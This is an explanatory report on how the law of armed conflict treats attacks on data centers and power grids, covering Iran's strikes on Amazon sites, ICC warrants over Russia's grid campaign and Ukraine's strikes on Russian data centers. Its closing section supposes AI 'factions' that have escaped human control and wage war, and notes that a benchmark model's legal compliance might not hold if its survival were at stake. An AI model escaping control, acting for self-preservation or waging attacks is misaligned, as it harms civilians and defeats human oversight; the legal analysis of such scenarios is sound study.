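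Legal opinions on Iran's March strikes on Amazon data centers differ in how strong their conclusions are. Just Security found no public evidence that any armed forces used the data centers. US rules generally keep military data in the United States or on American bases, though the US military could have used the Gulf sites to run AI close to the fighting. If there was no current or firmly expected military use, the strikes were unlawful. If there was, too little was public to judge whether the strikes were proportionate. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to find out what role the centers played, but an attacker has to establish that before striking.

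Moffet and Travers think the strikes were probably war crimes. They also argue that bombing any data center with both military and civilian users risks being indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only particular servers. Their conclusion that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers fits most commercial sites, which have no known military role, but is harder to reconcile with the prevailing view that military use can make the whole building a target.

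Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Moffet and Travers conclude that governments should keep military computing in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated center for defense data, so when North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. But Israel says that commercial cloud companies offer computing power its own data centers cannot match, and a government might argue that full separation is not feasible.

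### Whether data is an object

The rules protect civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as one. Some say it does not, because data is intangible. Others reply that the same rules should apply because an attacker can alter or destroy data much like a physical thing.

A hacker who erases a hospital's records without damaging its servers has destroyed a civilian object only if data is an object. Otherwise, only the consequences of the loss count, such as a patient dying after receiving the wrong drug. The permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain raises the same problem for physical attacks.

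Treating data as an object would also allow attacks on some of it. Military intelligence files and the weights of a military AI model could be military objectives. UNIDIR notes that an attacker might then destroy part of a data center to reach the data inside. The attacker would still have to consider whether it could delete the files by hacking instead.

### A power grid and the deaths that follow

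Schmitt says that an attacker that disables a power station must count any death, injury or illness it can reasonably foresee, including harm from the loss of hospital care, clean water, sewage treatment or emergency services. Drinkall's estimate of 10 deaths per strike on a power facility would therefore be too low for a legal assessment of a strike that caused a long blackout.

The limit of this duty is unclear. Mere inconvenience does not count, so difficulty reaching a bank account matters only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's function counts when nothing is physically damaged and nobody is hurt.

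Deaths with several causes are also hard to attribute. In Iraq in 1991, sanctions, displacement and chlorine shortages, as well as the loss of electricity, contributed to the rise in child deaths. An attacker could claim that it was not responsible for those other causes. But if it knew that a country already lacked chlorine and medicine, it could foresee that a blackout there would kill more people than one in a well-supplied country. After Iraq, no government can plausibly claim that disease from failed water systems is unforeseeable, even if it cannot predict the number of deaths.

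Backup power affects both sides of the proportionality assessment. If a military data center has four days of diesel, a two-day blackout gives the attacker little advantage, while people who depend on medical equipment at home may die within hours. A longer blackout could stop the data center, but it would also kill more people. Destroying the grid to stop a well-supplied data center is therefore hard to justify if the attacker could disable the data center more directly.

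### The American "war-sustaining" doctrine

The United States interprets the first condition of the test more broadly than most countries do. Its military manual allows attacks on objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". Under this doctrine, an attacker may destroy oil meant for export because the income from it pays for the war.

Most states and legal commentators reject the doctrine. Schmitt agrees that the link between income and fighting is too weak, since almost any productive business could be said to sustain a war. The military advantage is also uncertain because it depends on markets and on how the government spends the income. A refinery that fuels the enemy's army is a military objective regardless of what it earns.

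The Public International Law and Policy Group (2025), which supports Ukraine's position, makes an argument close to the American one. It describes the Russian energy sites that Ukraine attacks as relevant to the military and as sources of money for the war. Military relevance could satisfy the usual test if the sites supply Russian forces, but the funding argument would need the broader doctrine.

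If armed forces applied the doctrine to computing, they could treat a data center as a target because it earned money for the enemy. They could treat a chip factory that exported all its products the same way, so the doctrine would remove much of the protection that the two-part test gives the computing industry.

### The warrants over Ukraine's electricity

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other serious international crimes, has issued four arrest warrants over Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply. They cover the campaign that began in October 2022 and lasted through the winter. In March 2024 the court issued warrants for Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash and Admiral Viktor Sokolov. On June 24 it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, according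 to the ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024).

The war crimes charges follow the order of the legal test. The first charge is directing attacks at civilian objects. The second, for electricity sites that may also have served the military, is causing excessive civilian harm (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The court said the expected harm would have been "clearly excessive". This is a higher standard than the Protocol's, which bans attacks expected to cause "excessive" harm.

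The men also face a charge of crimes against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians under a state or organizational policy. Renault (2026), in *Strategy of darkness*, thinks this charge lets the court consider the combined effect of many strikes. That could matter because a hundred strikes may leave a city without heat even if each alone would cause only a short outage. The court has kept the details of the warrants secret, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighed later deaths. The warrants require only reasonable grounds to believe the men committed the crimes, which is far less than proof.

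Kobylash remained at large in November 2026, according to the International Criminal Court's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash*. Member states have a duty to arrest the men if they visit, but Russia is not a member of the court and does not recognize the warrants, and Renault thinks arrests are unlikely while Putin is in power. The court is also under pressure from the United States, which imposed sanctions on it in October 2026 (Sukhov, 2026, *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*).

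On October 26, 2026, a United Nations commission concluded that Russia's attacks on civilian energy infrastructure were war crimes and crimes against humanity. UA.News' *UN commission has called Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure war crimes* says the commission held Putin, Shoigu, Gerasimov and the current defense minister, Andrei Belousov, most responsible. It also reports that Ukrainian health authorities had documented deaths from cold in homes and hospitals. Newsday reports that Russia calls its attacks a legitimate part of its military campaign.

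LondonLovesBusiness' *From the Kremlin to The Hague* notes that the commission's findings do not automatically lead to new warrants. The ICC already has a warrant for Putin, but it concerns the transfer of Ukrainian children. The commission also considered Ukraine's strikes on Russian energy sites. It could not examine their effects in detail because Russia gave it no access, according to h.ua's *Комісія ООН: атаки Росії на енергетику — воєнний злочин* (2026).

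### Opinions on the October strikes in Russia

Ukraine's October strikes on Russian data centers also divided experts. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told Politico that the strikes probably violated the law of armed conflict, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, said a data center might be a military objective if it stored military intelligence or ran AI tools for military purposes. Hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

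Mačák's answer fits the public evidence better, because nobody outside the two governments and the companies seems to know what military work, if any, took place in the buildings. Bendett observes that Russian military AI shares some civilian computing resources, which makes such work plausible but does not show that it took place at a particular site. The Sberbank data center was still under construction, so Ukraine would have needed good evidence that Russia planned to use it for military work.

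The Yandex data center reportedly hit in Sasovo stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that the intended target was unclear. If Ukraine aimed at the plant and the plant was a military objective, damage to a civilian data center would count as incidental harm. The plant's military work would not justify aiming at the data center itself, because an attacker must assess each building separately.

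Retaliation would not justify the strikes either. Ukraine is a party to the Protocol, which bans reprisals against civilian objects, so each strike needs its own military justification.

### Whom the law addresses

States are the main subjects of the law of armed conflict. Customary rules on attacks also apply in civil wars, where they bind organized armed groups as well as governments. Individuals have duties too, and courts can try them for war crimes.

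An AI faction fits none of these categories clearly. It is not a state, and though it might be as organized and well armed as a rebel army, states wrote the rules for groups of people whose commanders can discipline them. The ICC can try only human beings. It can hold commanders responsible for forces they failed to control, but only if they had effective control in the first place. The developers of an AI system that had escaped human control might not meet that condition.

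People who worked with a faction would still have legal duties. A government that let AI systems choose its targets would remain responsible for the attacks, and a technician who knowingly helped a faction bomb a waterworks could face trial. The law might therefore restrain a faction that needed human help, if its helpers refused to take part in a crime.

A faction might also follow the law because of its training. The best model in *WARBENCH* usually complied with the law, but its answers do not show what it would do if its survival were at stake.

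Even a faction that followed the two-part test might do great harm. A data center running a hostile faction could serve as its headquarters and its weapon, so it would probably meet both conditions, and the power station supplying it might too. Other people who relied on that station would then depend on the attacker's judgment of what harm was excessive, for which the law sets no numerical limit. A faction that ignored the law might spare the same station because it needed the electricity. The lawfulness of an attack is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI faction would carry it out.
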